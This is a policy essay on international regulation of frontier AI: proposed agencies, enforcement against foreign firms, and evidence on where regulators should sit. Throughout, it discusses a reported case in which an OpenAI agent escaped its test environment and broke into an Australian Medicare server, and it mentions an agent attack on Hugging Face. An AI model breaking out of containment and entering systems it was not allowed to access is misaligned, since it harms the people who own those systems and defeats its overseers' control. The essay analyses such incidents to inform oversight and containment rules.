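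A network of national institutes is only as independent as its members. Under Trump, the American institute has shifted from safety towards national security and competitiveness, according to *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, an essay in Perfil by a former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The other institutes could do nothing about that. The institutes also all depend on developers' goodwill, so a developer can cooperate with the ones it likes and neglect the rest.

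PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to give such a network some leverage over developers. Middle powers would pool their institutes and test facilities, and would let developers sell in their combined markets only if they accepted testing before deployment and independent audits. The candidates include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. This is close to the EU's approach but would cover many more customers. It would require India and Brazil to agree with the EU on what counts as safe, and then to stop their own citizens from using a popular model that failed.

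The table compares the four designs. Where Trager and his co-authors leave a detail open, the table shows how the organisation they used as a model handles it.

| Design | Members | Power over developers | Seat | Funding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Willing states first, with scientists, civil society and companies | None of its own | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |
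| Standards board | States that sign a summit declaration | Indirect, through national law and trade | The FATF works from Paris | FATF members contribute | The FATF decides by consensus |
| Certification of countries | A small group at first, then any state | Indirect, unless a state asks it to monitor its firms | ICAO works from Montreal | ICAO members contribute | A board with frontier and other states, technical experts and civil society |
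| Network of institutes | Governments with a suitable institute | None | No headquarters | Each government pays for its own institute | No binding votes |

The interests of rich and poor countries clash most openly over voting. Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent board seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states enough influence that they will join. A plan from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, goes furthest. Each state would have at least one vote, and its total would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it has. Non-state members would hold a third of all votes. If those members were mostly developers, the firms would have a large share of the votes on their own rules, and the United States would easily outvote most other countries. That could tempt the United States to join, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a joint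 body.

### Who has asked for one

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published. They wanted mandatory testing of models before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capability levels. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

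Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the call by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) also lists Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended well beyond Europe. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call, and by November more than 30 countries supported it.

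The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent in September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency, so Britain's absence doesn't mean it opposes international rules.

The call isn't binding, doesn't create an agency and doesn't define the capabilities that would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also doesn't name a seat, and the word "explore" suggests that the governments haven't agreed.

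Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, according to an internal UN count that Regroup Playbook cites. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, Singapore a looser framework convention and Britain a set of global principles. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, but neither has the power to regulate.

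On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter with a narrower and more concrete demand. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They also wrote that developers should accept independent oversight and at first keep such models cut off from outside networks. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story about the letter, does not mention a proposed location for the body.

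A few days earlier Henna Virkkunen had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had just signed the call for an international institution. The two positions are compatible, since the EU might want other countries to have protections it already has. But if the EU thinks its own law is enough, it has less reason to give power to a new body.

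### The American position

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump wrote in a post that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). The administration argues that regulation slows innovation and that America must not fall behind China.

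The United States is also preparing to press allies to choose sides in the AI competition, according to a Reuters report cited in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. A country that joined an AI agency against American wishes might worry about losing access to American chips and models.

American developers are more open to the idea than their government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a global standards body in the summer, and Hassabis wants Washington to lead work on international standards. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI research. These proposals differ from Chesterman and Hall's in who would be in charge. Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that America is building its system from executive power and company plans, with "no treaty, no charter,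 and no vote".

Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join a standards board if their trading partners did. Both already belong to the FATF and ICAO, so they can accept this kind of body. But they joined those organisations in calmer times, and the current US administration has been leaving international institutions. Bremmer (2026) notes in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* that the two governments discussed a bilateral channel on AI at their September summit, but neither is willing to slow down. He expects a major crisis before any meaningful response.

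### The Shanghai organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China and Russia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. A month later, the essay in Perfil gave the number of countries as 38, perhaps because others had joined.

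When Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, he warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Many governments in poorer countries share that worry, with reason. The Global Partnership on AI, a rival forum hosted by the OECD, has 46 members. Other countries can join, but they must first endorse principles that many of them had no part in writing.

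China also has its own interests in the organisation. An essay in Perfil describes it as part of an effort to lead the writing of global AI rules. Prothom Alo's version adds that all of the founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has spent about $1.5 trillion on construction and investment abroad. Governments that adopt Chinese models and data centres through the new organisation will be more likely to adopt Chinese technical standards too. A cooperative body in Shanghai also lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power while Washington refuses. After Trump's remark about guardrails, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

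The organisation's job is to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping developing countries build and use AI. It will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. Press accounts of the agreement describe it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter. They mention no power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or fine a developer, so it appears closer to a development agency than to a regulator.

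It could still become important. Setting up an organisation with members, staff and a building takes years, and governments could later add safety standards to its work. But most of the countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call would probably not accept a regulator in Shanghai, whatever immunities China promised in the headquarters agreement. An inspectorate there would also have to oversee DeepSeek and Alibaba in a country whose government expects both companies to obey the party.

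### The Medicare case under a joint regulator

None of the four designs would have let an international official compel OpenAI to explain what its agent did in the Medicare portal. The proposed agency and the network's Australian member could have asked for an explanation. Under certification, the international auditors would have asked the US government why its law didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. If they disliked the answer, they could have withdrawn America's certificate, which would have punished every American developer for a gap in the law that only Congress could close.

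Common standards would have helped most with OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling the Australian government. If American law had included an international rule requiring developers to report intrusions to the affected country within 48 hours, Services Australia should have heard in mid-August. The same rule would have applied to a Fijian agency, which is an advantage over regulation by one market at a time.

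Auditing governments would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. But the scientists' containment standard might have prevented the intrusion if it had covered this agent and OpenAI had obeyed it, since a model cut off from outside networks can't reach a server in Canberra. The agent would have had to work from a stored copy of the public data.

No single government could have dismissed the head of a joint body for taking up the case. The United States could have left the body or withheld its contribution, and might have done so over a small intrusion in which nobody lost money. Australia would have been one of thirty or more members, with less control over the regulator than over one of its own.

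Australians would still have had some say through their government, as would people in any other member country whose systems an agent entered. How much say they had would depend on how votes were allotted. If each country had one vote, Fiji would have as much say as the United States, which would then have little reason to join. The think tank's plan would allot votes in proportion to AI companies, giving Fiji a single vote and the United States, home to OpenAI, far more.

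## Whether a regulator can compel a firm based abroad

People who want a home-country regulator say that only a developer's own government can force it to do anything, because only that government can send police to the laboratory. People who favour market regulation reply that a developer will obey voluntarily to avoid losing its European customers. The two sides mostly agree about the law but disagree about how much a developer would give up to keep its foreign customers.

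A regulator in a country where a foreign developer offers its service can fine the developer and ask local courts to seize the developer's money and property there. It can demand documents from a local subsidiary and question the subsidiary's staff. It can also try to get the service blocked, usually through internet providers or app store operators.

A foreign regulator has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco or stop a training run there, and an engineer who stays in California can ignore its summons. But a federal statute lets American judges order a company to produce evidence for a foreign proceeding, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court held that a European Commission investigation could qualify. A judge may still refuse, as the lower court in that case eventually did.

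### Why American courts don't collect foreign fines

If a firm with no assets in Europe ignores a European fine, the regulator has to try to collect it in the United States. American courts regularly enforce foreign judgments over private debts, but not foreign taxes or penalties. Lawyers sometimes call this the "public law taboo", according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. Most states have put this rule in statute, and the US has no general treaty that overrides it.

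Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another. A fine is an act of government, so an American judge who collected one for a foreign state would be helping that state govern people on American soil. The judge would also have to choose which foreign fines to collect, and might collect a privacy fine for France but refuse a censorship fine for China. Other countries generally follow the same rule, so a British court wouldn't collect an American regulator's fine either.

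Under a test the US Supreme Court set out in 1892, whether a law is penal depends on whether it punishes an offence against the public or compensates an injured person. A foreign government can therefore collect some debts. The Dutch state enforced two Dutch money judgments against a helicopter maker in Arizona because they were "not a fine or other penalty" (Arizona Court of Appeals, *Netherlands v. Helicopters*). If Australia won damages from OpenAI in an Australian court for the cost of securing the Medicare portal, a Californian court might well enforce the award, but it would not enforce an Australian fine for the same intrusion.

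Congress has made one narrow exception, for judgments that confiscate property, but it wouldn't cover a fine on an AI developer. The foreign government must have a suitable treaty with the United States, and the US attorney general must agree to help. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Federal Statute Relating to Foreign Judgments* (2025) describes how the Philippines used the exception to claim $40 million from a New York bank account of its former dictator, Ferdinand Marcos. The Philippines asked for help in 2015, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in August 2025.

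### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, has tested regulators' power over foreign firms more thoroughly than any other AI firm. It copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police and security agencies. Four EU countries have fined it about €96 million in total for breaking European data protection law, and Britain has fined it £7.5 million.

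| Country | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | The regulator sought American help just to notify the company |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | The consulate in New York couldn't deliver the decision |
| France | €20 million (2022) | Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and the regulator added €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | The regulator began investigating whether the directors were personally liable |
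| Britain | £7.5 million (2022) | Clearview appealed, and the case is still in the courts |

Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, published in June 2026, found no evidence of payment since. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not start collecting because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. A Greek official said the agency had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect to receive the money.

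Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). So far, regulators have not collected the money. They have had more success deterring potential customers. The Dutch agency warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal, and the company says it has no customers in the EU. But it had never fully launched there, so the fines may not be the reason. Europeans' faces also remain in its database.

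The British case is about whether the regulator had any power over Clearview. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that it did not. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work fell within the law's territorial reach, but held that the law didn't cover that kind of work, because the company served foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that a private company is not exempt from the law just because its clients are foreign governments, and that automatically collecting and sorting faces can count as monitoring people's behaviour even if nobody is watching. According to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19 to 21 October 2026. It had not ruled by early December.

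American courts will probably refuse to collect the fine even if the regulator wins every appeal. But Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview told the court the order to delete British data could put it out of business. The company probably would not have spent four years fighting a decision it thought was harmless.

European campaigners are now trying criminal law, which is easier to enforce across borders than a regulator's fine. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors take it up, the managers could face arrest when they travel to Europe. That might worry an AI executive more than a fine that can't be collected. But prosecutors would normally have to prove what the executive knew or intended, which is hard when an AI agent acted without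 anyone noticing.

A lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law led Clearview to accept a binding settlement in May 2022 that bars it from selling its database to private businesses or individuals anywhere in the United States. Its chief executive said the settlement changed nothing "on a material level" (Greig, *Clearview AI fined $20 million, banned from processing biometric data in Greece*), so it may have had little effect on the company's business. Still, an American court can punish Clearview if it breaks the agreement, and no European regulator has comparable power over the company.

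Clearview is close to the worst case for a market regulator because it had almost no European business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales and offices in Europe, and a subsidiary there can't easily claim that it never received a regulator's letter.

### Firms with something to lose

If a company with British assets doesn't pay a fine, Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator, can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom may have to hire private specialists abroad to work out who owns it (Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*).

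Ofcom finds it hard to enforce the Online Safety Act against most of the firms it has fined. When it demanded money from 4chan, an American message board, the site's lawyer replied with a picture of a hamster. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that firms had paid only two of eleven fines since March 2025. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged.

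4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington and lost in September 2026. The judge said 4chan was trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. He added that Ofcom would probably need an American court to enforce a judgment, and that 4chan could defend itself there.

Court proceedings can also delay the payment of fines by large companies. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has collected barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). Google, which the regulator fined €403 million in September 2026, has its European headquarters in Dublin, so it can't claim to be out of reach and will almost certainly pay if it loses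 in court. But an AI developer that could delay a fine for several years might release several generations of models before paying.

### Blocks and withheld products

A block can work much faster than a fine. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. In response, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks, explaining how it used personal data in training, and giving Europeans a form for objecting to that use.

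Like Clearview, OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, yet it changed its product within a month. It probably did so because the whole EU has the same data protection law and regulators in other member states had begun asking questions, so Italy's action threatened its access to a much bigger market. Italian revenue can't have been the main reason. When the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the company complained that the fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy during the period in question.

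The block hurt Italian users while it lasted. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days. It then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet restrictions. OpenAI refunded recent subscribers, which probably cost it very little.

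In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had released the weights of its main model, so an Italian company could still run the model on its own computers. Such an order could protect Italians from having their data sent to China, but it could do little about a model with dangerous capabilities once the weights were public.

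DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, and resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. A firm that ignores one market's regulator may obey another's, perhaps because it values the customers there more.

Developers can also keep a product out of Europe. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023, then launched it there in July with extra privacy controls after discussions with the Irish regulator. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, blaming EU competition rules. European customers waited months for these products, and the companies lost some sales but didn't have to change what they sold elsewhere.

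Apple did something similar in Britain after the government, according to press reports, secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users, as Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret* recounts. It kept offering that encryption abroad, so the people the British government was supposed to protect had less security than users elsewhere.

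### Models that nobody sells

Blocking ChatGPT would not have stopped the agents behind the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company hasn't yet put on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into somebody's server is certainly operating in real world conditions. OpenAI could answer that the Act defines such testing as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and that nobody intended this one.

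Other parts of the European rules do apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, or of learning that it will. A model's life starts with its main training run, according to the Commission's guidelines. Under the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers promise to assess risks throughout that life and to give the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it.

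These duties are useful for a model that will eventually be sold in Europe. But a developer could keep its most capable model for its own research, perhaps to help build the next one, and sell Europeans only a weaker product. It would then have a good argument that the Act doesn't cover the stronger model.

European legislators could close part of this gap by requiring any developer that sells in the EU to also control and report on its unreleased models. OpenAI would risk fines and the loss of European customers if it refused, but a developer with no European sales would risk almost nothing, as Clearview has shown.

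### American retaliation

The US government can also retaliate against countries that regulate American firms. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and technology rules. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That December, American trade officials named Mistral among the European companies they might restrict if the EU didn't change its policies.

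The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's technology laws, from entering the United States, along with four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Breton had left office in 2024, so the ban could not affect his decisions as a commissioner, but the prospect of a similar ban might influence a serving official who hopes to teach or work in America later.

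Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would let Americans sue foreign regulators in American courts. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, supports this approach in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

It is harder to show that any of this changed an enforcement decision. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and has since fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. The Google fine was far below the legal maximum of a tenth of worldwide turnover, but the Commission rarely imposes fines near that limit, so the size alone doesn't prove that it was afraid of Trump. The best evidence of interference in Brussels is that the trade commissioner held up an earlier Google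 fine, though for only a few days.

The British order to Apple is a better example of American pressure working. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would have exposed Americans' data. Later that year the press reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. If the reports are right, American pressure narrowed the order without ending it. An AI regulator could face the same pressure, and might keep its power over a product sold locally while giving up its demands about work in American laboratories.

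### What an AI case would have to show

No regulator has yet forced a frontier developer to change how it trains or tests models outside the regulator's own country. Italy came closest when ChatGPT went offline there for a month, but its regulator mainly won privacy notices, age checks and an opt-out form. These were a small burden compared with delaying a new model or letting outsiders watch every test.

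The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could test this. Suppose it ordered OpenAI to cut every agent off from outside networks during testing, including in California. The test would be informative only if OpenAI objected, since compliance would prove nothing if the company already wanted the change, and if the US government stayed out of the matter or took OpenAI's side. If OpenAI then complied, and an outside evaluator confirmed this from its logs, the supporters of market regulation would be right on the main point, at least for a market as large as the EU.

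Supporters of a home-country regulator would have the better case if OpenAI left Europe, if it paid the fines and carried on testing as before, or if the Commission withdrew the order after a tariff threat. None of these outcomes would be much evidence about Australia, which is a far smaller market.

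## Whether physical distance protects a regulator or leaves it uninformed

Legal power over OpenAI would be of little use to a regulator that didn't know what the company was doing, or that knew and preferred not to act. Putting the regulator's staff close to the laboratories should keep it better informed, but may also make it less willing to act.

Distance should weaken the kind of capture that comes from living near the industry. An inspector who lived in San Francisco would meet the engineers whose work she inspected when she picked her children up from school. If she was good at testing models, a laboratory could offer her several times her government salary, and she could accept without moving house. She would hear the developers' arguments more often than anyone else's, and she would have some reason not to make enemies.

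But distance also makes it harder for a regulator to find things out. A developer can email a test score to any country, but it's much harder to convey by email that the safety team is exhausted, or that a manager changed the subject when someone mentioned a particular test. A regular visitor picks up this "soft information", as economists call it, without trying, while an official 4,000 kilometres away has to know what to ask.

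Distance can protect a regulator and leave it uninformed at the same time, so what matters is which effect is stronger. Most of the evidence comes from American financial regulators, because they have many local offices and sometimes close one, which lets economists see what nearby firms do afterward.

### Companies near a securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American stock markets. In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) compared 331 companies that lowered their reported profits when they corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 with about 11,400 companies that made no corrections. For each of 985 counties, they subtracted the county's share of all public companies from its share of the correcting companies. A positive result meant the county had more misreporting than its number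 of public companies would predict.

Counties within 100 kilometres of the SEC's headquarters or one of its five regional offices had less misreporting. About 49 percent of the counties with the least misreporting were that close, compared with 27 percent of those with the most.

The paper's headline figure is that counties farther from the SEC were three and a half times more likely to have a company correct its profits downwards. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing a difference of 0.1 companies per county by 0.028, which is the rate per company. The average county had about 0.34 companies that made such a correction, so being near the SEC went with roughly 30 percent fewer corrections, which is still a large difference.

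Kedia and Rajgopal suggest two reasons why companies near an SEC office may be more careful. One is that the SEC is short of money and prefers cases that require little travel, and they found that it brought more enforcement actions against companies near its offices. The other is that executives near an office know more about how the SEC thinks, because they meet its staff socially and hire lawyers who used to work there. People who favour distance worry about these same contacts, but in this account they make companies more careful.

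Hu, Wang and Xin (2017), in *Insider Trading*, found that executives near SEC offices trade their own companies' shares less often than executives elsewhere, but make unusually high returns when they do. They might be more cautious, or they might have learned which trades won't attract attention.

Companies near New York or Chicago could also differ from others for reasons unrelated to the SEC. Kedia and Rajgopal accounted for several of these, including local growth and the quality of state courts. They also found no link between distance and corrections that raised profits, and such corrections are less likely to result from cheating. This makes it more plausible that the SEC's presence contributed to the pattern.

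Office closures allow a better test because only the regulator moves. Nguyen (2012), in *It is Easy to Be Brave From a Safe Distance*, used insider trading cases from the SEC's lawsuit announcements to study what happened after the agency closed its Houston and Seattle offices. Illegal trading rose significantly more at companies that had lost their nearest office than at similar companies elsewhere.

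A later version of the paper, *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2017), reached the same conclusion. Institutional Investor's *Insider Traders Less Likely to Get Caught if SEC Is Far Away* reports that an extra 100 kilometres between a company and the nearest SEC office was associated with 16.5 percent more illegal trades and a 6 percent lower chance of investigation. These figures describe distance in general, not the effect of the two closures. They may also be too low, because the study counts only trades that the SEC found, and the SEC probably misses more at companies it seldom investigates.

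Office closures don't always isolate the effect of distance, though. In 2024, the SEC announced that it would close its Salt Lake City office, soon after a judge had called its lawyers' conduct in a case a "gross abuse of power" and made the agency pay $1.8 million in legal costs, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). If fraud in Utah rose after that, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was distance or the agency's new fear of losing in court.

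The effect of distance depends partly on the regulator's budget. Kubick and Lockhart's *Proximity to the SEC and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2016) found that companies farther from the SEC were more prone to sudden falls in their share price, especially when the SEC's budget was relatively small. A regulator with enough money can send staff to distant companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Watching the Watchdogs* (2024) describes a study that tracked phones associated with the SEC and often found them at companies outside their home region. Most visits to company headquarters took place outside formal investigations, and larger companies received more visits.

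The SEC studies are less worrying for an AI regulator based far from San Francisco because it would have far fewer companies to watch. In the late 1990s the SEC had to divide its attention among more than 8,000 listed companies. An AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen frontier developers and could send staff to all of them every month, though it would still miss whatever happened between visits.

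### More power for offices that didn't move

In 2007 the SEC promoted six district offices, including San Francisco's, to regional offices. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*, the promoted offices got bigger budgets and more staff, and opened more cases. David Weber, Nina Xu and Kangkang Zhang compared companies in those offices' areas with companies elsewhere, before and after the change.

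Koon (2026), in *Study*, reports that companies under the promoted offices manipulated their earnings less. They also cut research and development spending by 6 percent, and their share prices became as much as 4.5 percent less volatile. Koon thinks managers became more cautious because they could no longer use accounting tricks to hide a failed project. Risk-taking fell mainly among managers with more reason to worry about their careers.

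None of the offices in this study moved, so it isn't evidence about distance, although people sometimes cite it that way. It shows that a local office with more money and authority changes what companies do. In AI, the side effect could be good or bad, since a more cautious developer might postpone a dangerous training run or might stop running the tests most likely to embarrass it.

### Banks that lost their local supervisor

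The bank studies examine work closer to an AI regulator's, because bank supervisors try to prevent failures instead of waiting for someone to break the law. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered American banks. The agency is based in Washington but does most of its daily work from more than 60 field offices. The researchers used old internal telephone directories to trace those offices from 1984 to 2014 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?*, 2017).

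When a field office closed, the banks it had supervised reduced their core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. It fell as a share of assets by 3.7 percent relative to unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area. The decline came from higher dividends, which these banks increased by 10 percent more than the other banks did, and not from bad loans. More of them failed two to three years later.

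Several details suggest that the closures caused this. The agency usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business, not because the small office's own banks were in trouble. State-chartered banks in the same places, which had other supervisors, didn't change. When a new field office opened, nearby banks did the opposite and built up capital.

It's less clear that the extra kilometres were the reason. If they were, the banks whose supervisors now had to drive much farther should have reacted most. In the strictest comparison by Gopalan and colleagues, this was true for only one of the two size groups tested. Some of the effect might have come from losing examiners who knew the bank.

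In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage studied office closures by three federal bank supervisors between 2002 and 2013, concentrating on small community banks. After a closure, the affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, much of it in riskier areas such as commercial property. They also became slower to set money aside for loans that were going bad. Banks that had lost an office before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. In this study, banks whose new supervisor was much farther away than the old one took more risk.

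### Why these studies don't measure capture

A distant regulator may fail to notice a problem, and firms that expect this may behave worse. The studies measure these two effects, usually called detection and deterrence. A captured regulator notices the problem but does not act on it, which is much harder to see in the data.

Capture could be mistaken for effective regulation. New York had 9.3 percent of the public companies in Kedia and Rajgopal's data but only 7.5 percent of those that corrected their profits downwards. The SEC's New York office may have deterred local companies from misreporting, or its staff may have been too friendly to make them correct their accounts. The SEC did take more action against companies near its offices, which counts against the second explanation, but nobody knows how many cases it quietly dropped.

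Lim and colleagues reasoned that if local bank supervisors had been captured, banks should have become safer once a more distant and less friendly office took over. The banks became riskier, so any harm from capture was smaller than the benefit of being close. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that moving supervisors away from banks to prevent capture "can be costly".

That result may not carry over to AI, because a frontier developer can offer its examiner far more than a community bank in Nebraska can. Small banks also get travelling examiners who leave after a few weeks, whereas an AI inspector might spend years with one company. Both differences make capture more likely in AI than in these studies.

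A direct test would compare how strictly near and distant inspectors judged the same firm, much as economists have compared state and federal bank examiners. Nobody has made this comparison for an AI company.

### Distance from the government

Some governments move regulators out of the capital to make them more independent of ministers. Norway did this in the 2000s, when it moved several agencies, including its competition authority, which went from Oslo to Bergen.

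Physical distance doesn't seem to have much effect on a regulator. *Agencification and location* (Egeberg and Trondal, 2011) surveyed many Norwegian officials and found that an agency's location made relatively little difference to its autonomy or influence. *Institutional geography* (Jacobsen and Trondal, 2023) used large surveys from 2006 and 2016 and found only a weak link between autonomy and distance. The political sensitivity of an agency's work mattered much more, presumably because ministers pay closer attention to controversial agencies. A minister can telephone an agency in Bergen as easily as one nearby, and still controls its budget.

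These surveys asked officials about their own autonomy, and officials may not notice or admit to every pressure. The surveys also covered only distance from ministers, not distance from firms. An American regulator in San Francisco would be far from the White House but very close to OpenAI. The Norwegian results suggest that this location would give it little extra independence from the president, particularly since AI is now so politically sensitive.

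### The move to Grand Junction

The US Bureau of Land Management decides who may drill for oil and gas on federal land, most of which is in the West. In 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would move the bureau's headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, a small city in western Colorado. Officials said decision-makers should be closer to the land they managed. The new headquarters shared a building with Chevron and a regional oil and gas association.

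There is no good evidence that sharing a building changed any decision, though it looks terrible. The administration wanted more drilling, and its appointees would have approved leases from Washington too.

The loss of staff did more obvious damage. The government moved 328 positions out of Washington, but only 41 employees went with their jobs, three of them to Grand Junction. The Interior Department later said the other 287 had retired or found other work. Staff in the bureau's state offices told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the vacancies had delayed guidance they needed. The Biden administration moved the headquarters back to Washington in 2021 and kept Grand Junction as a western office.

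In 1983, a supervisor of savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), which found that most of the examiners quit and that the savings banks took more risk afterwards. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to losing staff this way, because if a government moved its testers away from San Francisco to protect them from the laboratories' influence, the laboratories could hire the ones who didn't want to leave.

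### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and tries to limit the harm that such closeness can cause. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them a rent-free office and the same site access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

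The NRC pays the inspectors, although it gets most of its own budget from compulsory fees on the companies it licenses. Inspectors can't own shares in those companies, and they normally have to leave a plant after seven years. The drawback of this limit is that a new inspector needs a while to learn how the plant works. A seven-year limit would have little effect in AI, where people change jobs much faster. Barring inspectors from joining a developer for two years after inspecting it would probably be more effective, though it would also make them harder to recruit.

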